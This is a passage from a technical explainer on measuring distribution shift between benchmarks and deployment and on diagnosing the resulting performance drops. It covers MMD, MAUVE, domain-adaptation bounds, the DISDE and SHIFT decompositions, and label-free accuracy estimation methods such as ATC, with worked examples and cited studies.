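Here $\epsilon$ is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the tester accepts, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal curve. If the true accuracy is 52% and $\alpha$ is 5%, the test detects the difference 35% of the time with 1,000 inputs and 99% of the time with 10,000. Inputs used for training can't count towards $n$, so a more flexible classifier, which needs more training data, leaves fewer inputs for the test.

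A classifier's accuracy at telling two samples apart can be used to test whether they come from the same distribution. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas and Wasserman (2016) found that the power of this indirect test improves at the best achievable rate in a simple case, where the two distributions are normal with equal and known spread.

A more serious weakness is that a good classifier will use any difference it can find, such as a file format or the border that a particular scanner leaves around each image. It can then reach 100% accuracy on two sets of data that the deployed model handles equally well. None of the five steps involves the deployed model or its errors.

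### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, replaces the trained classifier with a fixed rule for similarity. The rule is a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that gives a number for how alike two inputs are. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest difference between the piles in the average value of any function from a set that the kernel determines. Its square reduces to three averages:

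$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are two independent benchmark inputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent deployment inputs ($y$ is not an answer here). The result is above zero if inputs resemble others from their own set more than they resemble inputs from the other set.

For the camera, let the kernel be 1 when two images share the same lighting and 0 otherwise. Two benchmark images match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, two site images match with probability 0.5, and a benchmark image matches a site image with probability 0.5. The squared MMD is therefore $0.82 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.32$.

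That kernel would give zero for any two piles with the same share of night images, even if one showed a motorway and the other a hospital corridor. Gretton and colleagues mention a less obvious case, a kernel that can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails. Other kernels, including the common Gaussian one, give zero only when the two distributions are identical. That guarantee applies to the full distributions, though, and testers have only samples from them.

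The standard test, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes it, rejects the hypothesis of no difference when the estimated MMD exceeds a critical value. But no test can be guaranteed to detect every difference at a fixed sample size, and Gretton and colleagues show why. Suppose $m^2$ inputs are drawn from $P$ to make a fixed list, and $Q$ is the distribution that samples at random from that list. $Q$ differs from $P$ because it can produce nothing outside the list. Yet more than half the time, $m$ draws from $Q$ contain no repeats, in which case they look exactly like $m$ draws from $P$.

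MMD is also harder to interpret than classifier accuracy. A tester can explain an accuracy of 70% to a hospital manager, but an MMD of 0.32 means little without knowing the kernel. How the two methods compare in power depends on the data. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, their neural-network classifier had a power of 100%, the full MMD test 91%, and a faster approximation to MMD 26%. On some other pairs of topics, the full MMD test did as well as the classifier.

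### MAUVE

*MAUVE* is a measure designed to compare a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones. It uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings from both sets together, which gives a histogram for each set showing the share of its texts in each cluster.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure for comparing histograms directly, becomes infinite when one pile has texts in a cluster where the other has none, just as the importance weight for fog did. MAUVE therefore blends the histograms in every proportion, $R_t = tP + (1-t)Q$, and measures each histogram's divergence from the blend. The two divergences, once rescaled, trace a curve as $t$ varies, and the area under that curve is the score. The score is near 0 when the piles hardly overlap and near 1 when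 they overlap almost completely.

The score can't reflect anything the embedding leaves out, or any difference between texts in the same cluster. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) calls the embedding crucial to the measure's success. The developers' documentation recommends MAUVE for relative comparisons under identical settings and describes the absolute score as less meaningful. One setting changes the absolute score without changing the order of the methods. The documentation also recommends at least a few thousand texts per pile, because small samples make the piles look too similar, but its quick demonstration uses only 100 per pile and gives a score of 0.99 for human text against machine text.

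Sources disagree about how stable the MAUVE score is. The documentation describes it as quite robust to the number of clusters if the samples are large enough, and the default is one cluster for every ten texts. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, finds that the score depends heavily on the number of clusters. As the sample grew, the score fell when the ratio of clusters to texts was fixed, but the score for two samples of real text rose towards 1 when the number of clusters was fixed. Anyone comparing MAUVE scores from different reports should therefore check the sample sizes and the clustering first.

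### From distance to a limit on error

None of these numbers is an error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that connects the two for classifiers with two possible answers. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models that training could have produced. Then for every model $f$ in that set,

$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big].$$

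The deployment error is at most the benchmark error, plus half the distance $d$ between the input distributions, plus the lowest combined error that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves on both. Two models in $\mathcal{H}$ may disagree at different rates on benchmark inputs and deployment inputs, and half of $d$ is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models. When a tester estimates $d$ from samples, the bound also needs an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

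The proof is short. Call the best joint model $h^*$.

- If $f$ is wrong on a deployment input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. The deployment error of $f$ is therefore at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
- By the definition of $d$, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the benchmark plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d$.
- On the benchmark they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $R_P(f) + R_P(h^*)$.

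Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the camera's task is to decide whether a person is in the picture, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains two models that disagree on exactly the night images. Half the distance is then 0.4, and the error at the site is at most $3.8\% + 40\% + \lambda$ by the bound. The actual error was 11%. The bound is so high because it must hold even for a model that fails on every additional night image.

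The classifier test can estimate the distance itself without labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this estimate can be too low, because finding the best possible classifier is computationally intractable. A guarantee needs a figure at least as large as the true distance. With very flexible models, the distance can instead be too large to be useful. If some pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$ can disagree on nearly all of one dataset and almost none of the other, half the distance approaches 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

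The term $\lambda$ is harder to estimate because it contains $R_Q(h)$, an error rate on deployment data, and computing an error rate requires correct labels. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, $d$ and a perfect classifier's benchmark error are both zero. Every model is wrong about each picture under one labelling or the other, so $\lambda$ is 1, and the bound correctly allows a deployment error of 100%. Without the swap, $\lambda$ would be 0, and no number of unlabelled pictures can show which value is right. With enough labelled deployment data to estimate $\lambda$ well, a tester could measure the model's deployment error directly.

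The remaining option is to argue from knowledge of the task that $\lambda$ is small. Ben-David and colleagues do this for Amazon product reviews, where the task is to tell praise from complaint. Words of praise mean much the same for a kettle as for a novel, so one model should be able to handle both. They took clothing reviews as the deployment data and trained on reviews of other products. The error was higher when the training product was more distant, so the distance was informative. But it was useless as a numerical limit on the error, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of guessing on a two-way task.

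### Prompts from real users

In the LENS study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (April 2026) measured both the distance between sets of user prompts and the performance of language models across them. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models, to build 192 settings in which a model learns from the prompts of one period, user group or region and then answers prompts from another. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 27 sets of prompts each, which gave 81 models.

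For each setting, the researchers also trained an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test setting. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. The researchers computed MAUVE on 1,000 prompts from each side of the comparison.

| What changed | Settings | Mean MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
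| Nothing (random split) | 72 | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate over the 192 settings was 73%, where the loss rate is the share of comparisons lost to a model trained on the shifted data. This is not a failure rate, because an answer can lose and still be good. It is also not a risk gap, because it compares two models on the same prompts. Even two equally good models would lose to each other fairly often. In the time settings, about 81% of comparisons end in a win or a loss, so equally good models would each lose about 41%, only slightly less than the observed 44%.

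For shifts over time, both the distance and the loss rate grew as the gap between training and testing lengthened. Across different kinds of shift, distance predicted the loss rate poorly. User groups were closer together than time periods by MAUVE, yet their loss rate was twice as high. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, and models trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California prompts lost 77% of comparisons. The distances also depended on the measure used. By perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text is to a language model, user groups were slightly closer together than random splits.

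Some of the difference in loss rates probably comes from the study's design. In a time setting, the oracle learned from a sample of all months up to the test month, including the months its opponent had learned from, so the two models had much in common. An oracle for a user group learned only from that group. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template, which may have given that oracle practice on near-copies of the test prompts. A regional MAUVE of 0.05 may partly reflect language, because one of the published Paris examples is in French even though the study kept only prompts classified as English.

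The models were small by the standards of 2026, and each was trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from a single source. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' requests and then offers it to new customers. They are much less relevant to large general-purpose models trained on prompts from many sources.

### Harmful-request benchmarks and ordinary traffic

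AdvBench and HarmBench are safety benchmarks of 520 and 400 prompts, respectively, that testers use to see whether a language model will produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

Kaur measured similarity by shared words and by sentence embeddings. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance also showed the separation. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from real traffic (0.014 to 0.020), so agreement between them wouldn't show that either one represents deployment.

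It is unsurprising that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic. Prompts on one theme are likely to be more similar to each other than to a broad sample of chat, and most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur acknowledges that the LMSYS queries represent ordinary use, and that a benchmark could be far from them but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one.

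Kaur also makes a purely logical point, which is the fog problem again. A benchmark run with no harmful output places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless we assume something that links the two distributions. In the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, a small $\lambda$ is one such assumption.

### When the distance misleads

Distance did not match harm at Guan and Zhou's hospitals, and the camera example shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose the benchmark has the same mix of day and night images as before, with an error of 3.8%, and is compared with two sites.

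At one site, the camera prints the date in the corner of every picture. The date doesn't affect the model's predictions, and the error is still 3.8%. But a classifier can use the date to separate the site's images from the benchmark's perfectly. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes models whose predictions depend on the date, half the distance reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound on the error exceeds 100%.

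The other site has no date stamp, but 4% of its images show fog, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its error is

$$0.96 \times 3.8\% + 0.04 \times 100\% = 7.6\%,$$

twice the benchmark figure. Half the distance is only 0.04, and even a perfect classifier would reach an accuracy of just 52%. With 1,000 images set aside, the test would miss the difference about two times in three. Half of those images would come from the site, though, and about 20 of them would show fog. A tester who looked through the images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the site would have a good chance of seeing the problem.

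## Splitting a drop in performance into its causes

A tester can measure a model's error rate in deployment directly with a modest number of labelled cases. If radiologists label 500 of a hospital's own scans and the model gets 27% of them wrong, its true error rate there is probably within four points of that. But 500 scans may be far too few to train a new model, and the tester can tell little from the error rate alone about what to fix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method for this situation called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It uses the labelled cases to estimate how much of the rise in error comes from a different mix of inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and answers.

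### Three steps from benchmark error to deployment error

The numbers in this hospital example are invented. In the benchmark, 80% of scans come from outpatients and 20% from inpatients. The model gets 10% of the outpatient scans and 20% of the inpatient scans wrong, so its overall error rate is 12%. At the hospital, 20% of scans come from outpatients and 80% from inpatients, and the error rates are 15% and 30%, so the overall error rate is 27%. Both the mix of patients and the error rate within each group have changed.

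Write $r_P(x)$ for the model's average loss on inputs of kind $x$ in the benchmark, and $r_Q(x)$ for the same average in deployment. To isolate the change in error rates, one has to compare $r_P$ and $r_Q$ on the same mix of inputs. The comparison only makes sense for inputs that both distributions can produce, since a benchmark without fog gives no value for $r_P(\text{fog})$. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$:

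$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are how common $x$ is in the benchmark and in deployment. The shared distribution gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both and no weight to inputs missing from either. The formula gives $0.8 \times 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16$ for both outpatients and inpatients, so each group makes up half of the shared distribution.

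The risk gap then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{harder familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

| Part | What changes | Error before | Error after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | Benchmark mix to shared mix, at benchmark error rates | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
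| Concept shift | Benchmark error rates to hospital error rates, on the shared mix | 15% | 22.5% | 7.5 points |
| Unfamiliar cases | Shared mix to hospital mix, at hospital error rates | 22.5% | 27% | 4.5 points |

Real inputs have too many features for anyone to write down $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. DISDE therefore trains a classifier to tell benchmark inputs from deployment inputs, much as in the classifier test, and uses its probabilities as weights. Each benchmark case is weighted in proportion to the probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case in proportion to the probability that it came from the benchmark. If the two samples differ in size, the weights need a correction. In a pool with equal numbers of benchmark and hospital scans, an outpatient scan has a 20% chance of coming from the hospital and an inpatient scan an 80% chance. Multiplying the benchmark's outpatient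 share (80%) and inpatient share (20%) by those chances gives 0.16 for each group, so the weighted benchmark is again half outpatient and half inpatient.

Each part of the rise points to a different remedy:

- If harder familiar cases account for most of it, the training data already contain the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. Developers can refit the model with more weight on the kinds that are common in deployment.
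- A large concept-shift part means that the model does worse on the same kinds of input. More weight on old data won't help much. Developers can label enough deployment data to train a new model, or look for a missing feature that explains why similar inputs now have different answers.
- For unfamiliar cases, they can collect and label more of the inputs that deployment produces often and the training data contain rarely or never.

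The division between familiar and unfamiliar cases can be somewhat arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Both groups of patients appear in the invented benchmark, yet 4.5 points of the drop are counted as coming from unfamiliar cases. The size of a part can also differ from the reduction in error that a remedy would bring. If the hospital's error rates returned to the benchmark's 10% and 20%, its overall error would fall by 9 points to 18%, whereas the table shows 7.5 points.

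### Census data with a planted cause

Cai and colleagues checked the method on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, and left education out of the model's inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with identical inputs have different chances of having a job in the two states.

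DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to concept shift, 0.8 to harder familiar cases and 1.4 to unfamiliar cases, with standard errors of a point or less. After Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. Adding a variable costs less than a new survey of Maryland. But the three numbers didn't show that education was the cause, so an analyst who hadn't built that cause into the experiment would have had to guess it from knowledge of the job market.

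Two further tests changed the inputs instead. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 points on the general population, nearly all of it on unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised its accuracy there from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, the training data included all ages but too many young people. Unfamiliar cases accounted for 5.2 points of the loss and harder familiar ones for 2.0. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the larger loss on unfamiliar cases had seemed to show that new data was needed. So before paying for new labels, it seems worth checking whether the unfamiliar cases are absent from the training data or just scarce.

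Some cases are also hard for any model to predict. In a supplement, Cai and colleagues give the example of people aged 18 to 25, whose employment is difficult to predict because they may or may not still be in school. They suggest also splitting the regret, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a model trained specifically for that population. If the loss is high but the regret is low, retraining would help little.

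### A remedy that moved the problem

The same method can show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues applied it to two models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a technique that makes a network learn internal features from which a classifier can't easily tell old images from new ones. DANN had not improved performance on the new images.

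For this comparison, Cai and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with each network's internal features. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, almost all of it from a change in the mix of features and essentially none from concept shift. With DANN, accuracy fell by 7.0 points, of which 5.3 came from concept shift. DANN had made the features of the old and new images more alike, as intended, but the same features no longer went with the same land uses. The $\lambda$ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound represents this risk.

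### How often the relation changes

The Maryland shift was artificial. To see what happens in data that nobody has altered, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets on income, health insurance, house moves, road accidents and taxi rides. They applied DISDE to 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the pairs, and for over 60% of the drop in 70% of them. (The paper's introduction gives a somewhat lower figure, with 80% of pairs "primarily attributed" to concept shift.)

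The share of the drop due to concept shift varied a good deal. Concept shift explained all of a 16-point drop between taxi rides in New York and Bogotá, but only 13% of a 6-point drop between health insurance records from 2010 and 2017. Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is so common in tabular data mainly because of missing columns. For example, local economic and political conditions affect people's incomes, but a census form doesn't record them.

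These percentages aren't reliable base rates for machine learning in general, because the pairs all had large drops, they mostly compared one place with another, and the data covered only economics and traffic. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that inputs change while the relation between inputs and answers stays the same.

Concept shift also limits the use of accuracy on the line. Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each and fitted a line to source and target accuracy. Source accuracy explained 75% of the variation in target accuracy for the insurance records from different years, 19% when models trained on Californian incomes were tested in Puerto Rico, and 4% for road accidents in California and Oregon. When concept shift is strong, ordinary benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide even for choosing between models.

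Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images and text, because a picture or a sentence usually contains most of the information needed to label it. The satellite model with ordinary training fits this. They make an exception for data with severe labelling noise, and medical images can come close to that. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. When a model trained on one annotator's outlines was tested against another's, the difference in annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in the overlap score, and the difference in images for 1.6%. When the imaging centre changed, images accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. The results varied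 so much between comparisons (the spread around the 7.4% was 8.9) that these averages are a poor guide to any one hospital, but they do show that the outline treated as correct can depend on who drew it.

### Finding the missing feature

The Puerto Rico case shows how an analyst might find the cause of a large concept-shift figure. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and its accuracy fell by 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place's data, weighted both samples to the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed most. The differences were largest for college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

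Jobs of this kind tend to need good communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, which suggested that language was a cause of the drop. The Census Bureau had recorded English proficiency, but the dataset left it out. Adding it cut the drop to 2.1 points. The same feature did not significantly improve performance in South Dakota, so it helped with one target without improving robustness in general.

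If no such feature exists, the decision tree can still show where new labels would be most useful. Adding 250 labelled cases from the group the tree identified improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues call this result preliminary.

### Drops concentrated in subgroups

DISDE splits only the average drop. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a method that looks for subgroups in which the drop is unacceptably large. The user decides how large a subgroup must be to matter and how large a drop is acceptable. SHIFT then uses one part of the data to find a subgroup whose drop seems to exceed the limit, and the rest to test whether that drop is real. It tests for covariate shift and concept shift separately. If a test finds a problem, further tests check which variables could explain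 it.

In one case study, a model trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska lost 13.7% accuracy on average in Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4%, and demographic variables could explain the decline. Singh and colleagues then compared two repairs. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables, raised it to 0.748. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. In one subgroup, the AUC was 0.418 after full retraining, which is worse than chance, and 0.664 after the targeted update, although both estimates were very imprecise.

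Searching for affected subgroups takes more data than estimating an average. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each distribution, SHIFT detected a planted covariate shift in a subgroup 94% of the time but a planted concept shift only 56% of the time. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that every subgroup is unaffected. SHIFT also lists a variable as a possible explanation when the data fail to rule it out, so a small sample can leave many irrelevant variables on the list.

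The other case study involved a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% between an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency department visits as an explanation for both covariate shift and concept shift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant drop in any subgroup.

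### What the split depends on

A data fault like the one at the hospitals can look exactly like a change in the world. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, discuss a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Suppose that 20 of every 100 subscribers are inactive and 12 of those leave, while 8 of the 80 active ones leave. A software fault then fails to match half of the active subscribers to their listening records and enters their activity as zero. The data now show 60 inactive subscribers, of whom 16 leave, so the leaving rate among "inactive" subscribers falls from 60% to 27%, although no subscriber has changed. A split based on these records would show concept shift, and the usual remedy of retraining would fit the model to the fault, but the service needs to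 repair its software.

Missing features have the same effect. Suppose the camera from the earlier example moves to a site with no street lamps, where half of the images come at night and the night error is 30% instead of 20%. Its overall error rises from 3.8% to 16%. If the analyst records only whether it is day or night, DISDE attributes 2.1 points of the rise to concept shift, even though the correct answer for each picture has not changed. If the analyst also records street lighting, unlit nights count as inputs missing from the benchmark, the concept-shift part drops to zero, and the remedy is to collect pictures of unlit nights. "Concept shift" in these results therefore means that the relation between the *recorded* inputs and the answers changed, which can happen even if the world works the same way in the new place.

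Unrecorded variables are a particular problem for methods that attribute any unexplained loss of performance to concept shift. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests for a change in the mix of borrowers and for covariate shift when a credit-scoring model gets worse, then attributes the remaining loss to the model itself. That remainder would also include the effect of anything the lender failed to record.

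Cai and colleagues warn against including any feature that identifies the dataset, such as a date stamp that only one camera printed on its pictures. With such a feature, the two distributions share no inputs, so DISDE has nothing to compare.

Cai and colleagues mention two alternative choices of shared distribution. One takes the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, and the other pools all inputs whose frequencies are not too different. For the camera with only day and night recorded, the concept-shift part is 1.7 points with the first and 3.0 with the second, instead of 2.1. Cai and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to the qualitative conclusions in their experiments, which suggests that the ranking of the causes is more reliable than their exact sizes.

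*Why Did the Model Fail?* takes another approach, which doesn't need a shared distribution. It treats the possible causes as players in a cooperative game and divides the drop among them. Gordaliza and colleagues use the same idea for brain scans. But each cause's share depends on which cause changes first. In the hospital example, changing the mix of patients first attributes 6 points to the mix and 9 to the error rates, and the opposite order reverses the figures. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, average over all the orders and give 7.5 points to each cause. DISDE also attributes 7.5 points to the changed error rates, but only because the example's invented numbers are symmetrical. Changing the mix first also requires a benchmark error rate for every kind of deployment input, which doesn't exist for conditions missing from the benchmark, such as fog.

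The remaining constraint is the number of useful labelled cases. DISDE relies mostly on cases that could have come from either distribution, so the less the two overlap, the fewer labelled cases contribute to the estimate. In the hospital example, 500 weighted labelled scans are about as informative as 320 unweighted ones for estimating the error on the shared mix. If the benchmark were 99% outpatients and the hospital 99% inpatients, the same 500 scans would be about as informative as 20 unweighted ones.

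## Estimating performance from deployment inputs without labels

DISDE needs labelled cases from deployment. A new site often has none, but it usually has unlabelled inputs, such as scans, photographs or questions. Several methods combine these with the labelled benchmark to estimate the model's error rate at the site. Some are surprisingly accurate, but each relies on an assumption about the missing labels, and the unlabelled inputs can't confirm that assumption.

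### Why inputs alone are not enough

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all of these methods. Even a tester who knows the complete benchmark distribution and exactly how often each input occurs in deployment can determine an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy only if the tester's assumptions leave exactly one possible relation between inputs and answers in deployment.

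The proof is by construction. Suppose the answers are "positive" and "negative", and the assumptions leave two possible relations, A and B. On some inputs, the chance of a positive must differ between them. Build a classifier that answers "negative" wherever a positive is likelier under A, and "positive" wherever a positive is likelier under B. On every one of those inputs it is wrong more often under A than under B, so its overall error is higher under A. The tester's data fit A and B equally well and therefore can't show which error rate is right. (Some other classifier might happen to have the same error under both, but the tester would need a reason to believe that.)

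An invented example shows how much can depend on the assumption. In the benchmark, half the cases are positive. A sign "a" appears in 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, and the model answers "positive" whenever it sees "a". It misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives, so its error rate is 20%. In deployment, "a" appears in 78% of inputs, up from 60% in the benchmark.

| Assumption | What stays as it was | Positives in deployment | Model's error |
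|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | "a" appears in 90% of positives and 30% of negatives | 80% | 14% |
| Covariate shift | 75% of inputs with "a" and 12.5% of inputs without it are positive | 61.25% | 22.25% |

The observed 78% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift, but the model would be doing better than its benchmark score under label shift and worse under covariate shift. Without any assumptions, its error could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

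Knowledge of the task can sometimes help decide between label shift and covariate shift. If "a" is a symptom, as fever is of flu, label shift is more plausible because the disease causes the symptom. If "a" is smoking and the positives have lung disease, a site with more smokers would look more like covariate shift. Sites can easily have both at once, in which case neither figure is right.

### Importance weighting

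Once the tester has chosen an assumption, importance weighting gives the estimate, as it did for the camera. The weight of a benchmark case is $q(x)/p(x)$ under covariate shift and $q(y)/p(y)$ under label shift. In the example, the model's mistakes are negatives that show "a" (15% of benchmark cases) and positives that don't (5%). The two estimates are

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad \tfrac{0.78}{0.60}\times 15\% + \tfrac{0.22}{0.40}\times 5\% = 22.25\%$$

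$$\text{label shift:}\quad \tfrac{0.2}{0.5}\times 15\% + \tfrac{0.8}{0.5}\times 5\% = 14\%$$

The label-shift weights require the share of positives in deployment, which the tester has to infer because nobody has observed it. If the share is $\pi$, then "a" should appear in $0.9\pi + 0.3(1-\pi)$ of inputs, and setting this equal to 0.78 gives $\pi = 0.8$. With real data, testers usually do the same calculation with the model's predictions in place of "a".

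Label-shift correction can go badly wrong if the predictions it relies on are unusable. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studied a probe, a small classifier that uses a video-language model's internal state to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer. On an outside benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with the cut-off carried over from the original data, and 87% of the time with a cut-off chosen for the new data using labels. A label-shift correction can't fix the old cut-off because it starts from the share of cases that the probe marks positive at that cut-off.

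Under covariate shift, the tester has to estimate $q(x)/p(x)$. DISDE gets similar weights from a classifier. Leest and colleagues mention the option of computing weights over a few slices of the data that matter for the model's errors, but the estimate then leaves out any change within a slice. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a standard adjustment of this kind on two altered versions of the MATH benchmark. The adjustment overestimated the model's performance on both, and by more where the alterations had changed the logic of the problems than where they had changed only surface features such as the numbers.

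The same paper proposes a worst-case bound that loosens as the assumed influence of the unobserved variables grows. When the assumed influence was large enough, the bound reached the true score. The tester still has to judge how much influence is plausible, and again the inputs don't show this.

### Average Thresholded Confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. Averaging the confidence over the deployment inputs gives an estimate of accuracy, but this estimate is usually too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

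Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on the benchmark can give a wrong estimate of deployment error. A calibrated model is right on 75% of the cases where its confidence is 75%. In the example, such a model would have a confidence of 75% on inputs with "a" and 87.5% on the rest, and averaging over the deployment inputs gives an estimated error of 22.25%. This estimate is correct under covariate shift but 8 points too high under label shift.

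Garg and colleagues proposed a different use of confidence, called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the model's error on labelled benchmark cases that it did not train on. Say it is 12%.
2. Find the confidence threshold $t$ that 12% of those cases fall below.
3. Run the model on the deployment inputs. The share that falls below $t$ is the estimated error.

If 20% of deployment inputs fall below the threshold $t$, ATC estimates an error rate of 20%. The model will be right on some inputs below $t$ and wrong on some above it. These two groups are equally large on the benchmark because $t$ is chosen to make them so. ATC's estimate is correct whenever they are also equally large in deployment. This is a weaker requirement than having every input on the correct side of $t$, but it is just as impossible to check without labels.

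Garg and colleagues tested ATC on corrupted and re-collected photographs, artistic renditions, satellite images, product reviews and online comments. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On natural shifts of ImageNet, one version of ATC missed the true accuracy by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.8 for the best earlier method. The gain was smaller elsewhere, such as on Amazon reviews, where the errors were 1.6 and 2.3 points respectively.

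ATC's estimates were less accurate on new kinds of input. BREEDS, a set of benchmarks made from ImageNet, groups the classes into broad categories so that the deployment data can contain kinds of animal or object absent from training. On one of these benchmarks, ATC's average error was 4.2 points with familiar kinds and 11.4 with new ones, and on another it rose from 10.3 to 18.3. ATC still did better than the alternatives on new kinds, but an error of 18 points is too large for most purposes, and it occurred when a tester has the least other information.

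Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simplified setting with one reliable feature and one misleading cue. If only how often the cue misleads changes, the threshold remains correct. If the range of the reliable feature narrows instead, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

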